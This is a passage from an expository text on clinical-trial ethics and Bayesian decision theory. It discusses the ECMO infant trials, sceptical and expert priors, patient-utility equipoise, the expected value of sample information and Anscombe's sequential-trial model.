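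Ware, a biostatistician at Harvard, then designed a second trial with doctors at two Boston hospitals. Their records for 1982 and 1983 showed that 11 of 13 babies with severe disease had died, so a trial might reveal a huge difference, but many babies might die in it. To limit deaths, the researchers planned to randomise babies in equal numbers until four had died in either group, and then give every later baby the other treatment. They reached that point after 19 babies, when six of the ten on standard care and all nine on ECMO had survived. The next 20 babies all received ECMO, and 19 of them lived.

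The p-value for the 19 randomised babies was 0.054, just short of statistical significance. Ware noted the irony that an ordinary trial with ten babies in each group would have been large enough to detect the difference he expected. He had rejected that design because eight or more of the babies on standard care might have died.

The third trial was much larger and included babies with other causes of lung failure. The UK Collaborative ECMO Trial Group (1996), in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, enrolled 185 babies from 55 hospitals between 1993 and 1995. The group randomly assigned each baby to ECMO at one of five specialist centres or to continued standard care at the original hospital. The steering committee stopped enrolment early on the advice of the data monitoring committee.

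| Trial | Method of assignment | Deaths on standard care | Deaths on ECMO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (published 1985) | Odds shifted towards the treatment that was doing better | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Harvard (1986–1988) | Equal numbers until four deaths in one group, then ECMO for all | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9, then 1 of 20 |
| British (1993–1995) | Ordinary randomisation, stopped early | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

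### The cautious reasonable sceptic

In *Comment*, an invited response to Ware's account of the Harvard trial, Kass and Greenhouse (1989) proposed that doctors may randomise as long as a cautious reasonable sceptic would be unwilling to state a preference for either treatment. This sceptic takes the earlier evidence seriously but knows how many medical breakthroughs have come to nothing.

To make the rule precise, they gave the sceptic a prior and two cut-offs, one below 0.5 and one above. The sceptic states no preference while the probability that the new treatment is better lies between the two. The same test applies before the first patient and at any point afterwards. The gap between the cut-offs should be wider when the disease is less serious or the evidence is weaker, because waiting is then more reasonable. For ECMO, the deadly disease favoured a narrower gap, but the poor evidence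 favoured a wider one.

The sceptic's beliefs can be hypothetical. A trial's planners imagine being cautious enough to find it ethical, write down what they would then believe, and ask whether any reasonable person could believe it. If not, they should not run the trial. This partly answers John Whitehead's complaint about the hypothetical beliefs of hypothetical individuals, because the sceptic's doubts must at least be defensible, but the planners still have to judge what is reasonable.

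Kass and Greenhouse then asked what such a sceptic should have thought after the first 19 Harvard babies. They measured the effect as an odds ratio, the odds of survival on ECMO divided by the odds on standard care, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. They counted a ratio of 1.5 as a substantial benefit. For example, it would raise survival from 60% to 69%.

A prior for this problem has two parts, one for the difference between the treatments and one for how well such babies do in general. Kass and Greenhouse combined six versions of the first part with seven of the second. They did this twice, applying the second part once to both groups and once only to the babies on standard care, which made 84 priors.

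Their preferred sceptic thought ECMO equally likely to be better or worse, and gave a 50% chance that the odds ratio was between one third and three. The planners of the Harvard trial designed it to detect a rise in survival from 20% to 80%, an odds ratio of 16. The sceptic was fairly open-minded, giving about a 12% chance to an effect at least that large, whereas the rule that Spiegelhalter and colleagues later proposed would allow 5%.

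The second part of the prior had to account for the 13 earlier Harvard babies, of whom only two had lived. Kass and Greenhouse gave them reduced weight, reasoning that if earlier patients were fully comparable with those in the trial, there would have been no need for a control group. One version was an equal mixture of the earlier record and a flat prior. Another used a broad curve centred on 50% survival. The table shows how the sceptic's conclusion depended on how the earlier babies' data were used, keeping the same prior for the difference between treatments.

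| Use of the 13 earlier babies | Probability that ECMO is better | Probability of a substantial benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Half and half with a flat prior | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Looser curve centred on 50% survival | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Full weight, applied to both groups | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Looser curve, applied only to standard care | 0.99 | 0.97 |

In the two versions that Kass and Greenhouse preferred, the probability that ECMO was better rose from 0.5 to about 0.95. Giving full weight to the poor past record made ECMO look less impressive because the record applied to both groups, and someone who expects all such babies to do badly has to attribute some of the success on ECMO to luck. When the looser curve applied only to standard care, the same record counted in ECMO's favour.

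Kass and Greenhouse also tried the prior of a sceptic who gave ECMO a 25% chance of being better. In the least favourable version, that probability rose to about 67%, and the probability of a substantial benefit reached 52%. They concluded that the evidence was "by no means overwhelming" but probably sufficient to end randomisation. They called the analysis illustrative and said they did not know the treatments well enough to draw firm conclusions.

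Ending randomisation after 19 babies is easier to defend than it looks from the p-value of 0.054, because by then even the hostile sceptic thought ECMO was probably better. But Kass and Greenhouse assumed that the trial was ethical when it began and chose their priors to fit, so their starting figure of 0.5 could not show whether anyone should have randomised the first baby.

### Should the Harvard trial have begun?

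Ware had made a Bayesian calculation to defend the decision to stop. His prior gave a probability of one third each to ECMO being better, worse and no different. When he ignored the earlier Harvard babies, the results from the 19 new ones raised the probability that ECMO was better to 0.89 and lowered the probability that it was worse to 0.01. When he included the earlier babies, ECMO was almost certainly better. Ware thought these figures made further randomisation hard to defend.

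Royall (1989), in *Comment*, applied the same priors to the ten babies randomised in Michigan. Before the Harvard trial had enrolled anyone, the probability that ECMO was better was 0.90 without the earlier Harvard babies and 0.9996 with them. If a probability of 0.89 justified stopping randomisation in Boston, the Michigan results had already justified not starting it. Ware's evenly divided prior, updated on the randomised babies from both trials, gives a probability of about 0.99.

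In his *Rejoinder* (1989), Ware agreed that the Michigan trial was important evidence and that Royall's result did not come merely from the choice of prior. But he did not think so little evidence should determine the treatment of hundreds or thousands of later patients. This concern is reasonable, but Royall had asked how likely ECMO was to be better for the next baby, and Ware answered by considering how much a firmer result would benefit babies outside the trial. If that benefit justified randomising at 0.90, it might also have justified continuing at 0.89.

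Berry (1989), in *Comment*, went further and said that the Harvard trial should not have taken place. He thought the investigators showed that they favoured ECMO when they called survival on standard care "unexpectedly high". He was also unpersuaded by the appeal to clinical equipoise, under which another trial would be ethical because some experts still doubted ECMO after this one. He did not think that a little uncertainty or a dissenting minority allowed doctors to give a treatment they believed to be worse.

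Ware replied that in 1986 he and his colleagues had not been convinced that ECMO was even as good as the best standard care. By the end of 1985 American doctors had reported only about 100 patients on ECMO, roughly half of them with the condition under study. He also pointed to coronary bypass surgery, where early uncontrolled studies had led to exaggerated claims. People can hope a treatment works without good reason to believe it does, so Berry's evidence about the investigators' hopes does not prove that they knowingly gave babies a worse treatment.

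Berry also objected that the parents had not been given a choice. Both American trials asked for consent only from parents whose babies were assigned to ECMO. In the Harvard trial, parents of babies on standard care were not told that there was a trial or another treatment. Ware said that telling them would have added to their distress without helping, because the hospitals offered ECMO for this condition only within the trial. Berry would have given all parents the evidence and let them choose, though he expected most or all to choose ECMO. The researchers would then have had to rely on earlier patients for much of the comparison.

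### How much should earlier patients count?

Berry thought that data from earlier patients could be relied on this heavily. He compared the 11 deaths among the 13 earlier babies on standard care with the one death among all 29 Harvard babies on ECMO, and called the result "a very compelling story". He knew that earlier patients may differ systematically from later ones, but blamed the lack of good methods for handling this on medicine's preference for randomised trials. He proposed a national database of patients and treatments as a better source of comparisons.

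But Ware acknowledged that his group had found the 13 babies by searching the records for subgroups with high mortality, which would tend to exaggerate the danger of standard care. Armitage and Coad (1989), in *Comment*, criticised him for using a prior centred on 20% survival when six of the ten babies on standard care in the trial had lived. They still found the evidence for ECMO fairly convincing, largely because the 20 babies treated after randomisation ended seemed to be at higher risk than the first 19.

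Royall's more general defence of using earlier patients' results was that a doctor who refuses to apply last year's results to this year's babies, or Michigan's results to Boston's, has no reason to apply a randomised trial's results anywhere else either. This is a good argument against ignoring earlier patients, but it does not show that their results deserve full weight. Doctors who apply a randomised trial's results elsewhere assume that the difference between the two treatments will be similar in their hospitals. A historical comparison requires the death rate on standard care to have stayed the same, and that rate can change whenever ventilation improves or doctors admit healthier babies.

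Worrall argues that whether the trials were ethical depends on what counts as evidence. If only randomised trials provide real evidence, nobody had good reason to think standard care inferior before a proper trial, and none of the three trials was unethical on that ground. If careful historical comparisons can also provide it, there may have been good reason to think so before any of the three, and all of them may have been unethical. Appealing to equipoise doesn't settle whether the trials were ethical, because people who weigh the earlier evidence differently will disagree about whether equipoise existed.

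His own test is whether the results could plausibly have arisen if ECMO did not work. He doubts that doctors in Michigan had picked healthier babies, since they gave ECMO to almost every baby with the condition. They made exceptional efforts for these babies, but he does not think extra care could turn 80% mortality into 80% survival. The early evidence looked telling to him, though his main argument does not depend on it.

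Another possible explanation is that standard care was no longer as bad as the old figures implied. In 1985 another hospital reported that all 15 of its babies with the condition had survived on a modified form of ventilation, although they may have been less ill. The apparent benefit of ECMO also shrank as the comparisons improved. The estimated gain in survival was about 60 percentage points based on the historical figures, 40 among the randomised Harvard babies, and 26 in the British trial, which included a wider mix of conditions. ECMO did save lives, but the early comparisons probably exaggerated how many.

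A prior can express this kind of partial trust. A researcher can count earlier patients at half weight, or at none, and see how much the answer changes. For the Harvard data, the answer ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 across the versions in the table, a smaller difference than the heated dispute would suggest. The choice of weight mattered more before the trial began, when only one baby had been randomised to standard care.

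### What still needed a judgment

Kass and Greenhouse gave no figures for the sceptic's cut-offs. Both of their preferred priors would have ended randomisation after 19 babies if the upper cut-off were 0.9, but neither would have if it were 0.97. Colin Begg, another discussant, thought 19 babies were far too few, yet said he would choose ECMO for his own child, and would have done so even if only seven of the nine babies on it had survived. He feared that medical research would collapse if everyone could act on such preferences. His disagreement with Berry was therefore mainly about how strong a preference has to be before randomisation must stop, and a more exact probability would not have resolved it.

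Ware also disagreed with Kass and Greenhouse about which probability to look at. Ware emphasised the 0.01 probability that ECMO was worse. Kass and Greenhouse preferred the 0.11 probability that it was no better, because they would expect doctors to recommend standard care if the two treatments saved equally many babies. Ware answered that 0.01 was the chance of choosing the inferior treatment if he stopped and chose ECMO. He was right if only survival counts, but the chance of equal survival matters more when one treatment is invasive, expensive and possibly harmful.

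The statistician Stuart Pocock, whom Worrall quotes, criticised the Harvard researchers for stopping too soon. He argued that weak evidence might have delayed the use of ECMO elsewhere and led to more babies dying. Macrae and Field (2016), looking back on the British trial in *Our study 20 years on*, agree that the poor quality of the two American trials had held back the wider use of ECMO. The British trial gave a firmer answer, but if its 92 babies on standard care had died at the same rate as those assigned to ECMO, about 24 fewer of them would have died. Deciding whether the firmer answer justified those additional deaths requires an estimate of how many later babies received ECMO because of the trial, which none of the priors contained.

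The published priors also covered only survival and left out brain damage, although fear of it was one of the main reasons for running the trials. After ten babies had entered the second phase of the Harvard trial, Ware asked two specialists in newborn care and two biostatisticians to review it. They advised him to resume randomising, partly because ECMO might still cause lasting harm, and he refused. To include this risk, the researchers would have needed a second prior, for disability, and a view on how much disability among survivors would outweigh a life saved.

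The British trial group did measure disability. Among the first 124 babies enrolled, one child in each group was severely disabled at age one. Ten in the ECMO group and six on standard care had milder impairments, but more children in the ECMO group had survived to be examined. Earlier results from the trial had shown that greater disability did not offset the gain in survival when McNally, Bennett and colleagues (2006) followed the children to age seven in *United Kingdom collaborative randomized trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*.

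## Whose beliefs and values should the calculation use?

A calculation that replaces equipoise needs probabilities for each treatment's possible results and values for those results. In the dispute over ECMO, statisticians chose the priors, and nobody said how much disability would outweigh a life saved. Researchers could get the probabilities and values from a panel of experts, from the patient, or, to try to keep personal opinion out, from published evidence alone.

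### A panel of experts

Joseph Kadane, the statistician who doubted that there should be a range of equivalence, wanted to use experts' priors to choose each patient's treatment. In *Toward a more ethical clinical trial*, Kadane and Sedransk (1980) proposed guaranteeing every patient a treatment that at least one expert thought best for that patient, given the trial's results so far.

*Bayesian Methods and Ethics in a Clinical Trial Design* (Kadane, 1996) describes interviews with patients who had just agreed to join a trial. The patients remembered little about the treatments or side effects, and many thought they had to sign the form to be treated at all. Kadane concluded that researchers must make the offer as good as they can, because patients may be in no state to look after their own interests.

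But Kadane did not think patients could choose their own treatments within a trial. If women with breast cancer chose between removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour, those who chose the smaller operation might differ from the others in ways that affect survival, and nobody could separate the effect of the surgery from the effect of those differences. He therefore asked what a determined patient with money and good connections could get outside a trial. She could probably see one leading expert and follow that expert's advice, so he wanted a trial to offer every patient something similar.

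Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital tried the scheme between 1984 and 1987 in a trial that compared the drugs verapamil and nitroprusside for high blood pressure immediately after open-heart surgery (Teira, *Frequentist versus Bayesian Clinical Trials*). The anaesthesiologist in charge chose four characteristics that might affect a patient's response, such as a history of high blood pressure, which gave 16 possible types of patient. In telephone interviews of about an hour, five experts predicted how patients would respond to each drug, and a computer turned each expert's answers into a prior.

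When a patient entered the trial, the computer calculated what each expert would expect from each drug in a patient of that type. If all five expected a better result from the same drug, the patient was to get it. If they disagreed, the computer was to choose at random, while keeping the two groups similar. After each patient's treatment, the computer updated all five experts' priors with the result, so the next patient benefited from it.

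Some types of patient were therefore more likely to get one drug than the other, which would normally spoil a comparison. Kadane's solution was to let the assignment depend only on recorded information. Write X for a patient's recorded characteristics, T for the treatment, O for the outcome and θ for the unknown effects of the drugs. What the data reveal about θ is then contained in the product, over all patients, of

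P(O | T, X, θ)

The probability of being assigned T drops out because it doesn't depend on θ once X and the earlier results are known. It would not drop out if a doctor chose the drug based on something unrecorded, such as how frail the patient looked. A drawback of the scheme is that once all five experts agree on the better drug for a type of patient, nobody of that type gets the other drug, so researchers can only estimate its effect on them from how other types responded.

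Twenty-nine patients completed the trial, 17 on verapamil and 12 on nitroprusside. The experts' updated opinions leaned towards verapamil, but the evidence was weak. The doctors and statisticians had misunderstood each other about how to measure success, so the trial used two outcomes. A programming error also kept the computer from following the intended assignment rule. Teira notes that this did not bias the comparison, since assignment still depended only on the patients' characteristics. But the rule was meant to protect patients, and it is unclear whether it protected all 29.

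Kadane argued that continuing such a trial raises no ethical question, because patients are already protected from clearly bad treatments, and that researchers need only ask whether more data are worth the cost. This seems too strong, because a patient may be assigned drug B even when four experts are 95% sure that drug A is better for that patient and a fifth puts the probability at 45%, which makes their average confidence in A 85%. A larger panel is more likely to include a dissenter, so it protects patients less. But if a small panel leaves out serious opinions, its eventual agreement may persuade few other doctors. One stubborn expert could also keep a bad treatment in the trial indefinitely, so Sedransk added a rule that no experimental treatment is guaranteed a long-term place.

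Kadane admitted that choosing the experts is also partly political. Nearly all doctors were convinced that Laetrile, a cancer remedy made from apricot pits, did not work, but pressure from Congress led to a trial anyway, which found that it didn't. Kadane interpreted this to mean that the circle of experts had grown to include doctors who believed in Laetrile. Under his scheme, one such doctor on the panel could be enough to keep patients receiving it.

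The scheme works best when results arrive quickly. At Johns Hopkins they were available about an hour after surgery, but Kadane accepted that in slow, chronic diseases researchers might learn little before the next patient arrived. The patients' own values played no part. The consent form said that the choice would depend on experts' opinions about their characteristics "rather than on an actual consideration of your case", and the computer compared the drugs only by their effect on blood pressure. Leaving out patients' values may be reasonable just after heart surgery, when most patients want the same thing, but it is much less reasonable when one treatment may lengthen life and the other may make it more pleasant.

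### The patient's own values

Richard Lilford, a health researcher at the University of Birmingham, argued in a series of papers from 1995 that doctors should supply the probabilities and patients the values. In *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of randomised controlled trials*, Edwards, Lilford and colleagues (1998) set out the resulting rule that when both treatments are generally available and have equal expected utility for a patient, that patient can expect to lose nothing by being randomised. They thought "uncertainty" was too vague a basis for trials because it blurs the difference between what people believe and what they want. Doctors could also use the word to avoid mentioning early data that might change a patient's mind.

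Lilford applied the idea to prostate cancer in a 2003 *BMJ* article subtitled "whose equipoise is it anyway?". Surgery may prevent some deaths but can also leave a man impotent. Invented figures show why two men with the same probabilities of these outcomes should choose differently.

Suppose a doctor thinks that a man with early prostate cancer has a 10% chance of dying from it if doctors only monitor him, and a 5% chance if they operate. The chance of lasting impotence is 20% with monitoring and 60% with surgery. Count death as a loss of 100, and let each man say how large a loss impotence would be on the same scale. If he calls it w, his expected losses are

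- surgery: 0.05 × 100 + 0.60 × w
- monitoring: 0.10 × 100 + 0.20 × w

| Loss from impotence (death = 100) | Expected loss with surgery | Expected loss with monitoring | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 11 | Surgery |
| 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | Neither |
| 25 | 20 | 15 | Monitoring |

The first and third men have the same disease and believe the same doctor, but the first should have the operation and the third should not. Only the second man is in equipoise. If a trial randomised all three because the profession was uncertain, the first and third men would each have an even chance of getting the treatment that is worse for them.

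*Patients' preferences for the management of non-metastatic prostate cancer* reports a study in which researchers asked 129 men at two London hospitals to choose between hypothetical treatments with different effects on life expectancy, energy, sex drive and other aspects of life. The men were willing to consider giving up some life expectancy to avoid side effects such as loss of energy, and older and younger men had different preferences.

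Requiring exactly equal utilities is fragile in the same way as Fried's rule, since few patients will be perfectly balanced. But patients who are nearly balanced lose very little by being randomized. A man who puts the loss from impotence at 12 has an expected loss of 12.2 with surgery and 12.4 with monitoring. Accepting randomization instead of choosing surgery raises his expected loss by 0.1, the equivalent of a one in a thousand chance of death. For a new treatment that patients cannot get outside the trial, Edwards and colleagues require only that its expected utility be at least as high as that of standard treatment, a condition many more patients could meet.

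New evidence can also change which patients are in equipoise. Suppose interim results suggest that surgery lowers the risk of death only to 8%. The balance point falls from 12.5 to 5, so the first man is now indifferent and the second should choose monitoring. A trial could therefore keep recruiting from a different group of men. This would work only if patients were told the interim results, which most trials keep secret.

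Lilford's approach avoids the problem Kadane saw in letting patients choose, because people with a clear preference stay out of the randomised comparison and the rest are assigned treatment at random. But it is demanding for patients. Edwards and colleagues concluded from their review that fully informed consent for everyone is unattainable, and that patients find abstract ideas particularly hard. They wanted doctors to explain trials as well as possible and ethics committees to provide further protection.

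### Can doctors' probabilities be trusted?

In *Ethics of clinical trials from bayesian perspective*, a reply to Lilford's article, Frankel, Sterne and Ebrahim (2003) argued that people should make medical decisions using posteriors, not priors. They said that a choice based on a prior without data behind it is a choice based on prejudice. They thought the prejudice would usually be the doctor's, even when the decision looked like the patient's, because patients tend to respect their doctors.

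Prostate cancer seemed to them a particularly bad example. Screening tells a man who feels well that he is at risk, and doctors then ask him to make an informed choice without good information. Surgeons recommend surgery and radiotherapists recommend radiotherapy, while few patients hear that leaving the cancer alone for now may be a good option. Frankel and colleagues feared that Bayesian language would bring back the "in my clinical opinion" attitude that evidence-based medicine had displaced. (Frankel was also an investigator on ProtecT, a trial of surgery, radiotherapy and monitoring for prostate cancer, so he had an interest in patients accepting randomisation.)

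Their slogan about posteriors does not help the man who has to decide today, because the posterior from last year's studies is his prior and he cannot use results that do not exist yet. But they were right that bad probabilities can mislead a patient who knows exactly what he values. Suppose a man puts the loss from impotence at 10. He should have an operation if his surgeon says it cuts the risk of death from 10% to 4%, but not if a more doubtful colleague says it cuts the risk only to 8%. His treatment then depends on which doctor he asks, even though his values are the same.

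The sceptical priors of Spiegelhalter and colleagues would restrain the surgeon, but they fit Lilford's calculation badly, because a patient choosing a treatment needs the most accurate estimate available rather than a deliberately cautious one. If a prior centred on no difference implies that the expected risk of death is 10% with or without surgery, any man who minds the risk of impotence at all should refuse the operation. Hardly anyone would then be in equipoise, so nobody could run the trial that might prove the sceptic wrong.

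A prior based on published evidence comes closer to what Frankel and colleagues wanted. The neutron therapy trial supports their view, because the earlier randomised trials were a better guide than the experts. But somebody has to decide which studies to include and how much weight to give them, as the arguments over streptokinase and the earlier Harvard babies showed. And if Frankel and colleagues were right that there was no good information on prostate cancer found by screening, a man could not have used published evidence to decide whether to accept randomisation.

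Researchers sometimes use a flat prior when evidence is missing. Teira describes ASTIN, a trial of a Pfizer stroke drug in 2000 and 2001, which began with a flat prior for the effects of different doses. The researchers based the expected recovery on placebo on a Danish database of 1,351 stroke patients who had received no drug treatment. Regulators did not worry about the prior, because it would have little influence on the final result. But a flat prior treats an implausibly large effect as no less likely than a small one, which no informed doctor believes. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) argues that default priors are simply wrong.

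A better safeguard might be for doctors to tell patients how much of their confidence comes from data. A surgeon could say how many comparable patients researchers have studied, much as n0 expresses a prior as a number of deaths. Patients could also see the surgeon's and the radiotherapist's estimates side by side. This would make it harder to mistake one specialist's opinion for fact, and it might also help trials. *Perceptions of equipoise are crucial to trial participation* reports interviews with 21 men invited to join ProtecT and concludes that their beliefs about equipoise were crucial to whether they took part.

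### The sponsor's optimism and the sponsor's outcomes

Drug companies have beliefs and values of their own. James Fries and Eswar Krishnan argued that equipoise is a false principle for industry trials. A drug reaches large-scale testing only after promising earlier results, they said, and the company then designs the trial to show the drug at its best. Every trial they reviewed had favoured the new drug. They proposed accepting a trial if its expected value for patients is positive.

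Ashcroft (2004), in *Ethics of randomised controlled trials*, compared their argument to using an informative prior that favours new drugs. He found the idea of biased design plausible, but pointed out that a run of successes does not prove the researchers were confident beforehand. He also thought the proposed test of positive expected value was too weak, because both treatments in a trial can be better than nothing while one is clearly better than the other. A doctor who relied on the test could therefore knowingly offer patients less than the best available treatment.

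Ashcroft's more important point is that a company can be right about its drug and still measure the wrong thing. A trial may test pain relief when patients care more about being able to move around. Even if the company correctly put the chance of better pain relief at 90%, those patients would have little reason to prefer the drug. Doctors may also want to know whether a drug or surgery is better for osteoarthritis of the knee, but hardly any trials compare them. Ashcroft expected that once doctors allowed for these problems, and for new drugs that disappoint, they would return to something very like equipoise.

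Neither sceptical nor evidence-based priors solve this problem. A sceptical prior lowers expectations about pain relief but leaves out mobility, and a prior based on published trials can cover only the outcomes researchers measured. Patients would need to influence the choice of outcomes before anyone calculated an expected utility.

Teira cites John Whitehead's observation that companies want to get effective drugs approved, regulators want to keep useless or harmful ones off the market, and doctors want to know how the treatments compare. These different aims make it hard to agree on a single set of utilities for a trial. The FDA official Robert Temple defended the usual 5% significance threshold on these grounds. He called it a foolish simplification, but did not want "a symposium for every new trial" to settle how much evidence was enough.

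### What an average hides

Kadane kept his five experts' priors separate. Averaging them, as Spiegelhalter and colleagues did with the CHART clinicians, can hide confident disagreement.

In *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023) imagine asking every expert how confident they are that new treatment A is better than standard treatment B, and plotting the answers. Clinical equipoise requires a reasonable minority of experts to favour each treatment, but that alone does not make a trial likely to produce knowledge that improves care.

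In each of the three invented panels below, the experts' average confidence that A is better than B is 50%. Suppose a trial produces a result that is ten times as likely if A is better as it would be if B is better, or the reverse, and every expert updates by Bayes' theorem.

| Ten experts' confidence in A | After a result favouring A | After a result favouring B |
|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | All at 91% | All at 9% |
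| Five at 5%, five at 95% | Five at 34%, five above 99% | Five below 1%, five at 66% |
| Eight at 40%, two at 90% | Eight at 87%, two at 99% | Eight at 6%, two at 47% |

The unsure experts all change their beliefs in the same way, but in the panel with two camps, nobody changes sides whichever way the trial turns out. Averaging the camps' priors and then updating the average would give 91% confidence in A after a result in its favour. Updating each expert first and then averaging gives 67%, and half the panel would still choose B. To bring those five experts to 95% confidence in A, the result would have to be 361 times as likely if A were better than if B were, compared with 19 times for the experts who began at 50%.

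Real camps may be even harder to persuade, because the table assumes everyone interprets the result in the same way. London and colleagues give the example of tolbutamide, a widely used diabetes drug. A large trial reported in 1970 that it was ineffective and possibly harmful, but many doctors were not convinced. London and colleagues suggest that supporters of a treatment develop further theories about how it works, which they can use to explain away a bad result. London and colleagues still think trials are valuable when experts have split into camps, but would prefer to run them sooner.

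Their ideal starting point is closer to the third panel, where most experts mildly prefer the standard treatment and a few strongly favour the new one. They think opinion was probably divided this way before the trials of vemurafenib, a drug for advanced melanoma that targets a particular mutation. The standard drug, dacarbazine, extended life only slightly and was hard on patients, so a few experts had high hopes for vemurafenib. In the third panel, a clear result in either direction leaves all ten experts on the same side of 50%.

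Experts may also put the probability that A is better near 50% for different reasons. They may have good evidence that the treatments are about equally effective, or they may know so little that laboratory work or a small early study would teach them more at less risk to patients. Asking each expert for a full prior, rather than this single probability, would distinguish these cases, because the prior would be narrow in the first and wide in the second. It would also distinguish an expert who expects a small improvement from one who hopes for a cure.

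London and colleagues think doctors should tell patients about these differences. People tend to distrust experts who disagree, so doctors recruiting for a trial of disputed treatments should explain the dispute before patients hear about it from a specialist who is certain of the answer. When a few experts hope for a large gain and most prefer a smaller but more certain one, patients can decide whether to take the risk. London and colleagues do not say how large a reasonable minority must be, or whether strong confidence on one side should outweigh mild doubt on the other. Averaging the experts' probabilities implicitly answers the second question by giving strong confidence more weight, so that two experts at 90% and eight at 40% average to 50%.

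## How is the value of continuing a trial calculated?

Once someone has settled whose probabilities and values to use, a committee can calculate whether further results would benefit later patients more than continuing the trial would harm the next participants.

### Perfect and imperfect information

The symbol d stands for a decision, such as which treatment doctors will use from now on, and θ stands for the facts nobody knows for certain, such as how well each treatment works. U(d, θ) is the value of decision d when the facts are θ. E is an average weighted by probability, and max means taking the decision with the best result.

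Someone who has to decide today can expect max E[U(d, θ)] at best. The *expected value of perfect information* (EVPI) is how much better she could expect to do if she learned the facts first:

EVPI = E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)]

The two terms differ only in whether the decision-maker chooses after learning the facts, as in the first term, or before, as in the second.

A real trial produces limited, noisy data, x, so she can only update her probabilities before choosing. The *expected value of sample information* (EVSI) is

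EVSI = E[max E[U(d, θ) | x]] − max E[U(d, θ)]

where the outermost average covers every result the trial might produce. For the two drivers with a new road to test, one morning's race was worth 1.6 minutes a day to each of them. Perfect information would have been worth 4 minutes.

Before costs, EVSI is never negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the results, and it is zero if no possible result would change her decision. It also cannot exceed EVPI, so planners can quickly rule out any trial that costs more than perfect information would be worth, whatever its design. The same formulas would apply to any costly experiment, including training a more capable AI system, though it is easier in medicine to say who pays and who benefits.

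*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* gives the stopping rule: end the trial when the EVSI from enrolling more patients falls below the cost of enrolling them. To use this as a replacement for equipoise, a committee has to count the health that participants lose by getting a treatment that currently looks worse. If M is the number of later patients, the trial should continue while

M × EVSI per later patient > expected loss to the next participants + other costs

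### A trial of a treatment that is probably worse

Suppose that the standard treatment succeeds in 50% of patients. Experts agree that a new treatment has a 10% chance of succeeding in 60% of patients and a 90% chance of succeeding in only 40%. Its expected success rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 40% = 42%, which is 8 percentage points below the standard. Giving it to 200 people therefore costs an expected 200 × 0.08 = 16 successes. (A control group would lose nothing, since its members would have had the standard treatment anyway.)

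Without a trial, doctors would keep using the standard treatment, which succeeds half the time. If they knew which treatment was better, they would switch only if the new one was. There is a 10% chance that it is, with a 60% success rate, so the expected success rate would be 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 50% = 51%. Perfect information is therefore worth 0.01 additional successes per later patient.

Here, 200 results are almost as useful as perfect information. Doctors should switch if at least 103 of the 200 people do well, and with that rule they would miss a better treatment less than 1% of the time. Since 16 / 0.01 = 1,600, the trial is worth running if it affects more than about 1,600 later patients, even though the experts are 90% sure that the new treatment is worse. The trial would be hard to justify under clinical equipoise, because the experts all favour the standard treatment.

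If p is the probability that the new treatment is better, and p is no more than one half, the number of later patients needed is 200 × (1 − 2p) / p.

| Probability that the new treatment is better | Expected successes lost among 200 people | Later patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 12 | 600 |
| 10% | 16 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 18 | 3,600 |
| 1% | 19.6 | 19,600 |

If the new treatment has a 50% chance of being better, participants expect to lose nothing, so the trial is worth running for the sake of a single later patient. Equipoise is this special case. As the new treatment looks worse, the number of later patients needed to justify the trial rises quickly but stays finite, so for a common disease even a 1% chance that the treatment is better could be enough. Many ethicists would object that this sacrifices the 200 participants, however many people benefit later.

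A smaller trial would lead to fewer lost successes among participants but provide less information. The next table shows the expected number of successes gained by later patients, minus the number lost by participants, for trials of different sizes.

| People given the new treatment | Net gain with 2,000 later patients | Net gain with 10,000 later patients |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 21 |
| 50 | 8 | 58 |
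| 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 200 | 4 | 83 |

If 2,000 patients will be treated after the trial, the best of these trials has 100 people. With 10,000 later patients, continuing to 200 people is worthwhile because even a small improvement in the decision affects five times as many patients.

### Looking beyond the next patient

Applying the rule to one patient at a time would be a mistake. In the example, even five successes in a row would raise the probability that the new treatment is better only from 10% to 46%, so doctors would still use the standard one. Because no result from the first five patients could change the decision, their results alone are worth nothing. A committee that compared each patient's information with its cost would therefore never start a trial that is clearly worth running.

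The solution is to plan backwards. Start with the last patient who could possibly enter the trial, and work out the best choice of treatment for every record of successes and failures that might exist by then. Then step back one patient at a time, using

V(record) = max{value of stopping now, E[V(record after the next patient)] − cost of the next patient}

This is a Bellman equation. Stopping is right only when no way of continuing is worth its cost. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* shows that the calculation is easy for trials with two treatments where each result is either a success or a failure. For a trial of up to 200 pairs of patients, it takes about 2.7 million steps, which a computer completes in under a second.

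### Anscombe's model

In a 1963 review of Peter Armitage's book on sequential trials, the statistician Francis Anscombe proposed a model that statisticians still use. *Anscombe's Model for Sequential Clinical Trials Revisited* (Jobjörnsson and Christensen, 2017) explains and extends it.

The *patient horizon*, N, is the total number of patients who will get either treatment A or treatment B, including those in the trial. The first n patients enter the trial in pairs, and one of each pair gets A while the other gets B. When the trial stops, the remaining N − n patients all get whichever treatment seems better. Anscombe assumed that results arrive immediately and that the treatments have the same costs and side effects.

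Let µ be half the difference between the treatments, so that a patient on A does better by µ than the average of the two, and a patient on B does worse by µ. (If B is better, µ is negative.) Within the trial these gains and losses cancel out. Let D be +1 if doctors choose A afterwards and −1 if they choose B. The gain, compared with giving everyone an average result, is

gain = µ × (N − n) × D

and the aim is to make its expected value as large as possible, given a prior for µ.

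Suppose that A succeeds in 55% of patients and B in 45%, that N is 10,000, and that 400 patients enter the trial. If doctors then choose A, the gain over an equal split between the treatments is 0.05 × 9,600 = 480 successes. If they choose B, they lose 480, so choosing the wrong treatment after the trial means 960 fewer successes. Giving everyone A from the start would have gained 500. The trial falls 20 short of that even if doctors then choose A, because 200 participants got B.

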